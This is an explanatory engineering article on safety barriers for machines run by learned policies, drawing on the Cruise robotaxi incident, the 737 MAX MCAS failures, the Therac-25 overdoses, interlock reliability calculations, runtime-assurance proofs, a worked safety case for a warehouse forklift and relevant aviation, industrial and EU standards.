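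Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without approval from Cruise's remote staff, because its recent data showed that a pedestrian had probably been hit and then lost from tracking. The staff had a video link within 5 seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. Waiting for them would have done little harm. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 10,000. After an unexplained collision, the software had no basis for estimating the chance to be that low.

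Koopman also criticizes the industry's term for the goal of such manoeuvres, a "minimal risk condition", because it means only a stable stop and does not guarantee the lowest risk. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. The central technical finding, that Cruise's own software caused the second movement, is still credible because it counts against the client. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car where it was.

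The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The official Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor for the angle (quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). The sensor was giving false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down even though the angle was not too large. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* describes a similar malfunction in the crash of another 737 MAX in Ethiopia five months later, which killed 157 people.

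The US aviation regulator's final review (FAA, 2020) identified MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the tail as safety issues. Limiting each command was ineffective because repeated commands could add up. Suppose each command moves the tail by 2 degrees and the pilots undo 1.5 degrees before MCAS resets. After four rounds, the tail is 2 degrees out of position and MCAS can act again. A backup that can intervene repeatedly therefore needs a limit on its total effect as well as on each action.

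FAA engineers did not review MCAS in detail during certification because Boeing presented it as a change to an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions, according to AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020). A backup policy can also miss detailed review because it too should rarely run.

Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that in the redesigned aircraft, MCAS switches off if its two sensors disagree about the angle. A disagreement shows that one sensor is wrong but not which one, so switching off is a good response only because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A backup policy that has to keep a plant safe cannot switch itself off whenever its sensors disagree. It needs a third sensor to help identify the wrong reading, or an action that is acceptable whichever reading is right. For the Cruise car, staying where it was would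 have been such an action.

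## When should the last barrier be hardware?

A backup policy needs a computer, a model of the plant and an estimate of the plant's state. An error in such an estimate caused the Cruise car to drag a pedestrian. An interlock only compares one or two measurements with a fixed limit and responds with one fixed action, such as closing a valve. Hardware works best as the last barrier where a simple measurement reveals the danger and a simple action, usually cutting off energy, removes it, as is often true of a pressurized tank. A car in city traffic has no such measurement or action.

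### Mechanical, electrical and software interlocks

A mechanical interlock relies on the shape or strength of a physical part, such as a bar that blocks a machine's start lever until someone closes the guard. An electrical interlock uses switches and relays, for example to break the motor's power circuit when the guard opens. A software interlock is a rule in a program, such as one that keeps a pump from starting while its inlet valve is closed.

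Simple hardware can fail in only a few ways, so engineers can analyse it more completely than code. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists four ways a shutdown valve can fail: it can fail to close, close late, close for no reason, or leak when closed. A circuit of ten relays, each open or closed, has 1,024 combinations, and a technician with a test rig can try them all. A program with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, and although most never occur, engineers have to show which ones can.

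Many devices that look like hardware interlocks depend on code. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on a series of radiotherapy accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups designers still use. A relay that opens only on a program's command is really a software interlock. Norway's offshore rules address this by requiring that control-room operators can bring a facility to a safe condition without using any programmable part of the shutdown system. Companies meet this requirement with a panel of individually wired buttons, according to Lundteigen (2026) in *Safety Instrumented Systems*.

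### From sensor to valve

The process industry calls its automatic protection a safety instrumented system. Each task it performs, such as preventing excessive pressure in one tank, is a safety instrumented function. Lundteigen describes a typical one for a tank on an offshore platform:

1. A pressure transmitter used only for protection sends its reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps.
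2. A logic unit compares the reading with a "high high" limit, set above the "high" limit that sounds an alarm.
3. If the pressure is above the limit, the logic unit switches off the current to a small solenoid valve.
4. The solenoid valve releases the air that was holding the main shutdown valve open, and a spring closes it.

The function closes the valve by switching something off, so a power cut, a broken cable or a loss of air pressure also closes it, which engineers call fail-safe design. The transmitter's scale starts at 4 milliamps so that a dead wire can't be mistaken for low pressure. The learned policy is not part of this chain, so it can't raise the limit or hold the valve open.

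Fail-safe design causes more false trips, since a blown fuse can stop production. It also doesn't work for equipment that needs energy to work, such as a fire pump. Such equipment needs batteries or a second supply, and the British regulator HSE treats these supplies as part of the safety system.

### Safety integrity levels and proof tests

IEC 61508, the general international standard for these systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It measures a function that seldom has to act by its probability of failure on demand, and one that acts often by its rate of dangerous failures, meaning those that stop it from protecting the plant.

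| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The valve that jams unnoticed once in 50 years, and so fails on 1 per cent of demands if engineers test it yearly, is one case of a general formula. If *λ* is the rate of hidden failures and *T* the time between proof tests, in which technicians operate the function to see whether it works, then on average

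probability of failure on demand ≈ *λT*/2

A device that averages one hidden failure per million hours and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours) has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.0044, which is in the range for safety integrity level 2. If the operator tests it only every three years, the average rises to 0.013 and the device drops to level 1.

The formula holds only if every test finds every fault. If the test misses one failure in ten, and those failures stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years, the average is 0.0083, nearly twice as high.

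### Voting

On the 737 MAX, MCAS acted on false readings from one faulty sensor. Safety functions often use several sensors and a voting rule to avoid this. Under one-out-of-two voting, either of two sensors can trip the plant, while two-out-of-three voting requires at least two of three sensors to agree.

The table compares the options using Lundteigen's formulas for missed demands. Each sensor has one hidden failure per million hours and a yearly test. It gives a false alarm once in ten years, and technicians repair it within three days.

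| Sensors needed to trip | Emergencies missed | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 1 in 228 | 10 years |
| One out of two | 1 in 39,000 | 5 years |
| Two out of two | 1 in 114 | 6,100 years |
| Two out of three | 1 in 13,000 | 2,000 years |

These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. If a tenth of all failures and false alarms affect every sensor at once, one-out-of-two voting misses one emergency in about 2,200 and two-out-of-three voting misses one in 2,000. The two are then almost equally safe, but two-out-of-three voting still has a false trip only about once a century, compared with once in five years for one-out-of-two voting, which is a good reason to pay for a third sensor.

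Voting can also be built into pipework by placing two shutdown valves in a row on the same pipe. This is a one-out-of-two arrangement, because either valve can stop the flow. Valves deserve the extra attention because, Lundteigen reports, built-in self-tests often catch none of their dangerous failures, compared with typically 80 to 99 per cent in logic units and 70 to 90 per cent in sensors.

Engineers find the failure probability of a whole function by adding those of the sensors, the logic and the valves. Lundteigen does this for three sensors with two-out-of-three voting, one logic unit and two valves in a row, and gets 0.00075. Lundteigen calls this level 2, although it falls in the range for level 3. The calculation leaves out failures with shared causes. If these make up a tenth of the sensor and valve failures, the total is 0.0024, which is in the range for level 2, and the valves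 account for about 60 per cent of it.

### When the policy keeps tripping the interlock

The formula *λT*/2 is meant for functions that seldom have to act. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts it to functions with at most one demand a year and two demands per proof test. A conventional controller that stays well away from the operating limits may easily meet these conditions. A learned policy may not, because production is often most profitable near a limit, and training rewards the policy for operating there. Exploration during training can add demands.

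*SIL Determination* (King, 2013) shows how the usual calculation of accident rate goes wrong. A device that fails dangerously once in 25 years and is tested yearly has a probability of failure on demand of 0.02. Multiplying this by 100 demands a year gives two accidents a year. But the device fails only once in 25 years, and an accident can't happen while it works.

For a single device with *D* demands a year, King gives the accident rate as approximately

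*λ*(1 − *e*^(−*DT*/2))

If demands are rare, this is close to the usual product, *D* × *λT*/2. If demands are frequent, the exponential term vanishes and the accident rate approaches *λ*, the device's dangerous failure rate, because nearly every breakdown is followed by a demand long before the next test. The table applies both calculations to the device with one hidden failure per million hours.

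| Demands per year | Years between accidents, by multiplying | Years between accidents, by King's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,280 | 2,340 |
| 1 | 228 | 290 |
| 10 | 23 | 115 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 114 |

If a new policy raises demands on the device from one every ten years to 100 a year, a 1,000-fold increase, accidents become about 20 times as frequent. Monthly proof tests would barely help, because after the device failed, an accident would usually happen before the next test. The operator needs a device that breaks less often, another layer behind it, or a policy that causes fewer demands.

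This is why the standard switches to failures per hour for functions that act more than once a year. In *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, King applies this measure to a drum that collects waste gas in an oil and gas plant, where operators expected about 22 demands a year. A bursting disc and a valve with a pin that breaks under pressure backed up the shutdown function, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing. Escaping gas had a 20 per cent chance of igniting. To keep explosions below one in a million years, the shutdown function could fail at most once in 20 years, which is level 1. The low-demand calculation would have called for level 2, at greater cost. King found that functions that act this often are a minority in the process industry, making up 1 to 10 per cent of functions in five small samples.

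Frequent demands can also make the rules stricter. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, explain that the process-industry standard requires a level 2 function to keep working after any single hardware fault if it has more than one demand a year, but not if it has fewer. A new policy that causes more demands could therefore make unchanged shutdown hardware non-compliant. In their example, also a waste-gas drum, the low-demand calculation would require 36 proof tests a year to cope with 20 demands. They reject this as unrealistic, partly because so many tests would wear out the equipment.

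The limit on the accident rate applies only to devices that break at random and stay broken. A valve with a design fault, such as closing too slowly for a very fast rise in pressure, will fail whenever the pressure rises that fast, even when the valve is new. Every extra demand on such a device is another chance of an accident, and a policy that approaches the safety limit in unfamiliar ways may produce more of the demands the device can't handle.

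A softer safeguard that acts before the interlock can reduce how often the interlock has to act, and Winther and Fredriksen recommend this for plants with a shutdown function. The *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* (2024) describes a training rig that shut itself down whenever its cart passed a position limit, and then needed a person to reset it. To let training run unattended, the researchers added software that steered the cart back to the centre when it came near the limit and set all commands to zero if the pendulum spun too fast. The built-in shutdown remained as a backup in case the software failed.

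### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated cancer patients with electrons or X-rays. It had no learned controller, but its history shows what can happen when software replaces hardware interlocks. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, used lawsuits and government records to reconstruct six massive overdoses that occurred between June 1985 and January 1987, when only eleven of the machines were in use.

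Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made the Therac-25, had helped build an earlier model, the Therac-20, by adding a computer to a machine that could work without one. The Therac-20 kept that machine's mechanical interlocks and had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and chose not to include all of these protections. One programmer wrote the software, partly by reusing routines from earlier models. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and gave no justification for the figure.

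On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor back and corrected the entry. One part of the program had already accepted the first entry and missed the correction while it was setting the machine's magnets, which took about 8 seconds. Another part registered the correction and moved a turntable to the electron position, but the beam kept its much stronger X-ray settings. The software did not check that the turntable position matched the beam settings.

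The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to continue. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000. The patient died five months after the overdose.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault and found that it depended on how fast the operator edited the entry.

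The Therac-20 contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, new students sometimes blew its fuses or tripped its breakers three times a week. After hearing about the Therac-25, Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced the problem to the students' editing. Leveson and Turner explain that independent circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the error that killed patients on the Therac-25 was only a nuisance on the Therac-20. The machines differed in other ways, but this is about as direct a comparison as accident records can offer.

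The hardware also hid the bug. The university had put up with the blown fuses since it acquired the machine, and nobody had recognized them as a sign of dangerous software. A plant operator who treats a learned policy's trips as routine could make the same mistake.

The Therac-25 had an interlock that cut off the beam, but it took 0.3 seconds, and by then the patient had received a massive dose. An interlock has to act before the harm is done, so engineers specify its response time as well as its reliability.

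Canada's radiation protection authority had asked AECL for more hardware interlocks in November 1985, four months before the first accident in Tyler. AECL had blamed a July overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, on a faulty switch. It modified the machines and announced that they were safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns that winter, the hospital did not suspect an overdose, partly because of that announcement. A second patient in Yakima received an overdose in January 1987, after the Tyler fault was known. AECL recalled the machines that year and added hardware safeguards.

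Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on one coding error, since poor engineering and slow reporting also contributed. They argue that fixing individual bugs could not have made the machine safe, because "there will always be another bug".

### Where fixed limits fall short

An interlock can prevent only the hazards that show up in a few measured quantities. Even chemical plants may not have simple limits on those quantities. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) notes that safety constraints in chemical process control are often implicit or change over time. Suppose a reactor can safely reach 180°C with one recipe but only 150°C with another. A trip fixed at 150°C stops the first recipe unnecessarily, while a trip at 180°C doesn't protect the second. A computer could change the limit to suit the recipe, but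 then the interlock would depend on software again.

An interlock also needs time to act between the control failure and the accident. In railway signalling, one wrong green light can put two trains on the same track, so there is no separate safety system to correct it. Lundteigen explains that engineers instead build the signalling system itself as a safety system, to safety integrity level 4. They could not build a neural network to that level if nobody can verify it.

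Shutting down can be dangerous too. Some chemical reactions have to run to completion to avoid a runaway, and an airbag that inflates for no reason can make a driver lose control. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, point out that after a false trip of a railway's signalling, staff have to direct trains by hand and may send two into the same section. Restarting a plant is also risky. The safety trips on the X-62A, a research jet that learned policies have flown, return control to a pilot. A higher safety level does not remove this problem, and Lundteigen notes that level 4 equipment may stop production more often, and that process plants usually combine several functions at levels 1 and 2 instead.

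People also bypass interlocks. Technicians do it for maintenance or to start up a plant, and operators do it when false trips become a nuisance. False trips are more likely with a policy that runs close to the limits. Bypassing the device with a probability of failure on demand of 0.0044 for four days a year raises its average to 0.015 and drops it from level 2 to level 1. If someone forgets to end the bypass, the device provides no protection, although the safety analysis still counts it. Attackers have also broken into networked safety controllers, which is a reason to keep at least one barrier with no network connection, such as a relief valve.

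## How is the whole system tested and approved?

Engineers usually present the evidence for a safety layer in a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The evidence starts with a list of hazards and ends with the machine's service record. Each step relies on earlier ones, so a correct proof may still rest on an incomplete list of hazards.

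In a warehouse, for example, a learned policy might drive an automated forklift truck at up to 3 metres per second. A monitor uses a laser scanner to detect people, the backup policy brakes the truck, and a switch in the bumper cuts the motor on contact.

### Hazards and the written constraint

In a hazard analysis, a team goes through everything the truck does and asks what would happen if it did each thing too late, too fast or not at all. The resulting list shows which hazards the team considered, but it can't show that the team thought of everything. Suppose the list includes collisions but not tipping over. With a raised load, this truck tips if its cornering acceleration, *v*²/*r*, exceeds about 3.3 m/s². On a bend with a radius of 2 metres, that happens above 2.6 m/s. The present policy takes the bend at 1.5 m/s, so its tests don't reveal the missing hazard.

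Engineers then turn each hazard into a condition that the monitor can check. For collisions, the condition is that the truck must have stopped before a person can touch it. Writing the condition down lets everyone test against the same requirement, but if it misstates the hazard, every later test will check the wrong thing.

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe a simulated delivery vehicle whose goods are at risk after about 20 time steps in a danger zone. They required the vehicle to stay no longer than that, but their tests compared the limit with the average time per trip. The average was 15.9 steps, but many trips could still have exceeded 20. Two of the formal properties printed in the paper also seem to swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. Read literally, they require a collision on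 at least 60 per cent of trips. This is probably a misprint, since the reported results make sense, but a reviewer who didn't write the constraint should look for such errors.

### Measuring the machine

The monitor's calculation depends on a model of the truck and on assumed limits on disturbances. Suppose the brakes deliver at least 1.5 m/s², the whole layer responds within 0.3 seconds, and people approach at no more than 1.6 m/s, a walking speed that machine-safety standards commonly assume. At full speed, the truck travels 0.9 metres before the brakes act and 3 metres while braking. A person walking towards it covers another 3.7 metres in that time, so the monitor has to act when someone is 7.6 metres away.

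Engineers validate the braking figure by loading the truck to its limit and measuring how hard it brakes on the worst floor they expect. If 59 stops all reach 1.5 m/s², they can be 95 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of stops under those conditions fall short. Showing with the same confidence that at most one stop in a million falls short would take about 3 million tests. Engineers therefore add a margin based on the physics of the brakes and keep measuring in service.

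These tests miss conditions nobody included, such as spilled oil. If oil reduced braking to 1 m/s², the truck would need 10.7 metres. The limit on walking speed can also be wrong, because people in warehouses sometimes run.

### Proving the monitor and the switch

Once the model and the limits are fixed, engineers can prove that the switching rule keeps the plant safe whatever the learned policy does. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, did this at NASA for a general Simplex system. They used PVS, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. Their rule has three conditions, in which *S* is the safety constraint, *M* is the monitor's test for leaving the untrusted controller in charge, and *G* is a condition under which the backup can safely take over:

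1. At the start, *S* holds, and so does *M* or *G*.
2. From any safe state, *S* keeps holding while the untrusted controller runs between checks, and if *M* fails, *G* holds.
3. From any state where *G* holds, the backup maintains *S* for as long as it runs.

If an engineer proves these conditions for a particular aircraft, the general theorem implies that the whole system is safe. The proof treats the untrusted controller as a black box and assumes only limits on what it can do, such as a maximum speed. It also allows for the monitor detecting a problem late, since checks may be up to *τ* seconds apart. A second version of the rule covers systems that return control to the untrusted controller.

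Slagel and colleagues applied the rule to three simple models of drone flight. In one, a fixed-wing drone must stay inside a circular airspace. The untrusted controller may fly the drone anywhere in an inner circle. When the drone enters the surrounding ring, the backup turns it and flies it back to the centre. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance the drone can fly between checks plus twice its turning radius. For a drone that flies at up to 28 m/s, turns at 0.2 radians per second and is checked every half-second, the minimum width is 294 metres. The equations for the turn leave out wind. A steady wind of 10 m/s would carry the drone about 157 metres during a half-turn, more than half the width of the ring.

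In another model, a drone follows a leader and must keep a minimum distance behind it. Suppose both fly at 5 to 15 m/s, the follower can brake at 2 m/s², and the monitor checks once a second. In the worst case, the follower closes 10 metres before the monitor reacts and another 25 while braking, so the monitor needs 35 metres beyond the minimum distance. The formula printed in the paper gives only 24 metres because it counts the follower as already braking during the delay.

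Slagel and colleagues say the proof revealed a limit on the time between checks, which in this example is 5 seconds. But at 5 seconds the printed formula gives no extra distance, although the follower could close 50 metres between checks, so a monitor built from that formula would be unsafe. Either the paper misprints the formula or the theorem covers something narrower than the text describes. The proof files are public, so an assessor can find out which.

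### Cheaper proofs of code

A proof of the switching rule doesn't cover the program that carries it out. Engineers can also prove that the program matches the rule, but this used to take a lot of effort. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, whose proof took years of expert work.

AI is making such proofs much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, which a separate program called Rocq checked. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that start-ups want to verify software in hours or days.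 A monitor is often a small program, so cost is becoming a poor reason to leave one unverified.

Anthropic's proofs show that certain programs won't crash in specified ways, under stated assumptions about their inputs and the computer. They cover programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor. A forklift's monitor could have such a proof and still calculate the wrong stopping distance. Its engineers would also need to define the correct distance precisely and prove that the monitor calculates it.

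Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue that the hard part of verification is now making sure that the definitions match the real program and that the theorem expresses what the engineers wanted. A proof checker confirms only that the theorem follows from the definitions. In one benchmark they cite, AI-written models of real software scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax but only about 46 per cent for matching the software's behaviour.

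In another example, an AI system had to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system restricted *x* to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A proof about a monitor could go wrong in the same way if its assumptions about speed and braking contradicted each other.

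The software that verified code runs on can also contain errors. The blog post *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) reports a memory error in the support software for a verified compression program. The seL4 project warns that its proofs rest on assumptions.

Proofs can't validate the physical model, however easy they become to produce. A proof can show that the forklift's monitor calculates 7.6 metres from its four inputs, but someone still has to drive the truck and measure whether its brakes deliver 1.5 m/s², which depends on their linings and the floor.

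### Timing, faults and simulators

The proof assumes that the monitor runs on time, so engineers need separate evidence that it does. The forklift's 0.3 seconds has to cover the scanner, the monitor's calculation and the brakes. If the response took 0.5 seconds, the truck and a person walking towards it would be 0.9 metres closer by the time the brakes acted.

The longest delay measured over many runs of the monitor may be shorter than the longest possible delay. Timing analysis instead calculates an upper limit from the program's instructions and a model of the processor. That limit may be wrong if other programs compete for the same memory and the model doesn't account for it. Neither method shows whether the monitor's answers are correct.

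In fault injection, engineers cause failures on purpose, for example by freezing the scanner's last reading, cutting a cable or making the policy send a speed of infinity. If the layer handles 300 randomly chosen faults without failing, the 3/*n* rule supports a failure rate below 1 per cent for faults of those kinds. The test doesn't show how the layer would respond to kinds of fault the engineers didn't include. It can also miss mistakes in the specification, because a layer that correctly follows a bad rule passes.

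A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real safety computer to a simulated truck. This can uncover faults that tests of the individual parts miss, such as one program sending speeds in kilometres per hour to another that reads them as metres per second. Engineers can also stage hundreds of near-collisions without endangering anyone. But if the simulator uses the same braking model as the monitor, the test can't reveal errors in that model. A separate team should therefore build the simulator from its own measurements.

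### Staged operation and records from service

Testing on the real machine often starts in shadow mode, in which a person drives and the policy's commands are only recorded. The recordings show where the policy's commands differ from the driver's in real conditions. They don't show how well the policy would handle the results of its own driving, because the person controls the truck.

The policy might then drive in a fenced-off area, and after that among people at 1 m/s. At that speed, the monitor has to act when someone is about 2.2 metres away instead of 7.6, so a moderate error in the model matters less. But some problems, such as tipping, appear only at higher speeds. No stage includes enough hours of testing to reveal very rare failures.

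Once the truck is in regular use, the operator can record every intervention, every false trip and the braking achieved at each stop. If the weakest braking each month drifts from 1.9 to 1.6 m/s², technicians can replace the linings before braking falls below the 1.5 m/s² assumed in the monitor's calculations. These records are the only evidence from real conditions of use, but an unknown hazard may not show up in them until it causes an accident. Operators still need proof tests because the records also provide little evidence about a protective function that never has to act.

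### Evidence about the policy

Imrie and colleagues' paper presents AMLAS-RL, a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It adapts AMLAS, an earlier method for networks that learn from labelled examples. In six stages, the team defines the policy's role, sets its safety requirements, plans the training and tests, trains the policy, verifies it, and checks it in the complete system. Each stage adds evidence and part of the argument to the safety case. If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one.

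Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of training data to inspect, because the policy's own actions determine the data it trains on. AMLAS-RL therefore examines whether the simulator is accurate and whether training covers enough situations. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers so they can't tune the policy to pass it.

In the example, the vehicle had to reach its goal on at least 60 per cent of trips, spend no more than 20 time steps in danger zones, and hit the obstacle on no more than 10 per cent of trips. The verification team also started the vehicle close to the obstacle, a situation that random starts rarely produce.

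| | Developers' tests | General verification | Started near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in danger zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed the general tests, and a mathematical model built from another 5,000 trips also met the requirements. Only the targeted tests exposed the policy's weakness. In those, it reached the goal on six fewer trips than required out of 250, which could easily be chance. The extra time in danger zones is the clearer failure, because even the average was over the limit.

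A policy that may hit something on one trip in ten is far from safe enough to work among people without a safety layer. Imrie and colleagues suggest adding a shield if problems appear once the policy is in the complete system. If a system will have a safety layer anyway, it would make sense to plan the policy and the layer together, since the policy's tests show how often the layer will have to act.

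### The policy is retrained

Suppose the warehouse retrains the forklift's policy to make more deliveries per hour. The truck, the monitor and the backup stay the same, and the policy can still send commands to the motors only through the safety layer. The table shows how the retraining affects the evidence.

| Evidence | After retraining | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Review | The new policy may do things the old one never did |
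| Written constraint | Stands unless the review adds a hazard | A collision is as harmful as before |
| Braking tests and walking speed | Stand for the same speeds, loads and floors | They depend on the truck and the people around it |
| Proof of the monitor and switch | Stands | It allows for any command from the policy |
| Timing | Stands if the policy has its own computer | A larger network on a shared chip could delay the monitor |
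| Fault injection | Repeat for faults in the policy's output | New software can fail in new ways |
| Hardware-in-the-loop tests | Repeat a selection | Data formats and units may have changed |
| Rates of interventions and false trips | Measure again | They depend on how the policy drives |
| Staged operation | Repeat, perhaps more quickly | The new policy has never driven the real truck |
| Service record | Keep for the hardware, restart for the policy | Old hours show little about new behaviour |

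The hazard review is the easiest item to skip and may be the most important. Suppose the new policy saves time by taking the 2-metre bend at 3 m/s. The cornering acceleration is then 4.5 m/s², well above the 3.3 m/s² at which the truck tips. No one is nearby, so the monitor lets the command through and the truck falls over. The proof is still valid because it covers only collisions. A reviewer who compared the two policies' speeds on bends would probably have noticed the change. Engineers could then add a speed limit for bends to the constraint, but they would have to extend the proof and repeat the tests that depend on it.

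The intervention rate has to be measured again for a new policy, even if the hazards are the same. Suppose the safety case assumes that the layer has to prevent a collision at most once in 100 hours and fails to do so once in 100,000 demands. A fleet of 50 trucks, each running 4,000 hours a year, would then average one collision in 50 years. If the new policy needs the layer to prevent a collision every two hours, the fleet would average one collision a year. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 hours of representative driving without an intervention would support the original assumption, and ten trucks could drive those hours in 30 hours.

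The kind of demand on the safety layer may also change. If the old policy mostly met people in open aisles and the new one meets them at blind corners, the layer's failure rate of one in 100,000 may no longer apply. Engineers should replay the new encounters through the monitor before they reuse that figure.

### Standards for aircraft

The clearest official support for reusing evidence in this way comes from *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), published by the industry standards body ASTM. The standard is mainly for drones, and ASTM lists it as the active edition. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative or addition to the usual aviation practice of assuring each component during design. One benefit it lists is that a manufacturer can upgrade the unassured function after certification with minimal changes to the approval.

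In exchange, every component other than the learned policy has to meet the level of rigour set by the aircraft's safety assessment, including the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and an "input manager" that checks incoming data before the others use it. The standard counts any violation of the predefined limits as a failure of the runtime assurance system, whatever the learned policy did to cause it. It leaves the integration of hardware and software to other standards, so complying with it doesn't complete a safety case.

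European guidance focuses more on the learned component. In its March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for evidence about the training data, the learning process and the finished model. It also allows extra safeguards where engineers can't fully explain the model. However, the paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and it leaves reinforcement learning for later guidance. In November 2025, the agency published its first formal proposal based on this work.

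### Standards for industrial plants

IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010, covers the whole life of an electronic safety function, from hazard analysis to decommissioning. It calls for more rigorous methods at higher safety integrity levels. Its software part advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above. That advice counts against using a learned monitor in the safety function, but it doesn't prevent a learned policy from running the process outside that function.

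IEC 61511, whose second edition appeared in 2016, applies the same approach to process plants. It requires a safety assessment before the hazard is present and an analysis of the effects before anyone modifies the safety system. Operators must also compare how often the safety system is called on to act with the rate assumed in its design. A plant that installs a new learned policy without changing its shutdown system must therefore still check whether the policy causes more shutdowns.

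Neither standard gives much guidance on neural networks. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469, was a first attempt to fill the gap. It discusses monitors that switch between controllers, supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits, and how far IEC 61508's software requirements can apply to AI. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without imposing requirements.

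Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists three subjects for the first part: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The forklift belongs to the second group. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will give examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

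In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several partner countries published joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to make sure people can override the AI, to plan for running the plant without it, and not to let language models make safety decisions. The principles aren't binding, but an operator who ignored them might struggle to justify that after an accident.

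### European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from 20 January 2027 and would cover the forklift. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A conventional monitor with fixed rules avoids this requirement, even if a learned policy drives the forklift, so manufacturers have a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety layer. It is unclear from the wording whether the requirement covers a network that stops learning before the machine goes on sale.

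The AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products and the product needs an independent assessment. A component can qualify because it performs a safety function or because its failure would endanger people. The forklift's policy could qualify under the second test. The manufacturer might argue that the safety layer prevents the policy's failures from endangering anyone, but that would be hard to argue for tipping. The requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, technical records and human oversight. The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date for such products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028 at the latest.

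### How much evidence should the policy need?

Engineers disagree about how much less evidence they should demand of a learned policy when the system has a trusted safety layer. Those who would demand much less can cite NASA's theorem, which holds for any policy within the stated limits. They can also argue that effort is better spent on the layer, because tests of a neural network are expensive and never demonstrate the required failure rates. Zheng and colleagues likewise want engineers to concentrate on the complete system, because a model's strong benchmark results don't establish that the machine around it will fail safely.

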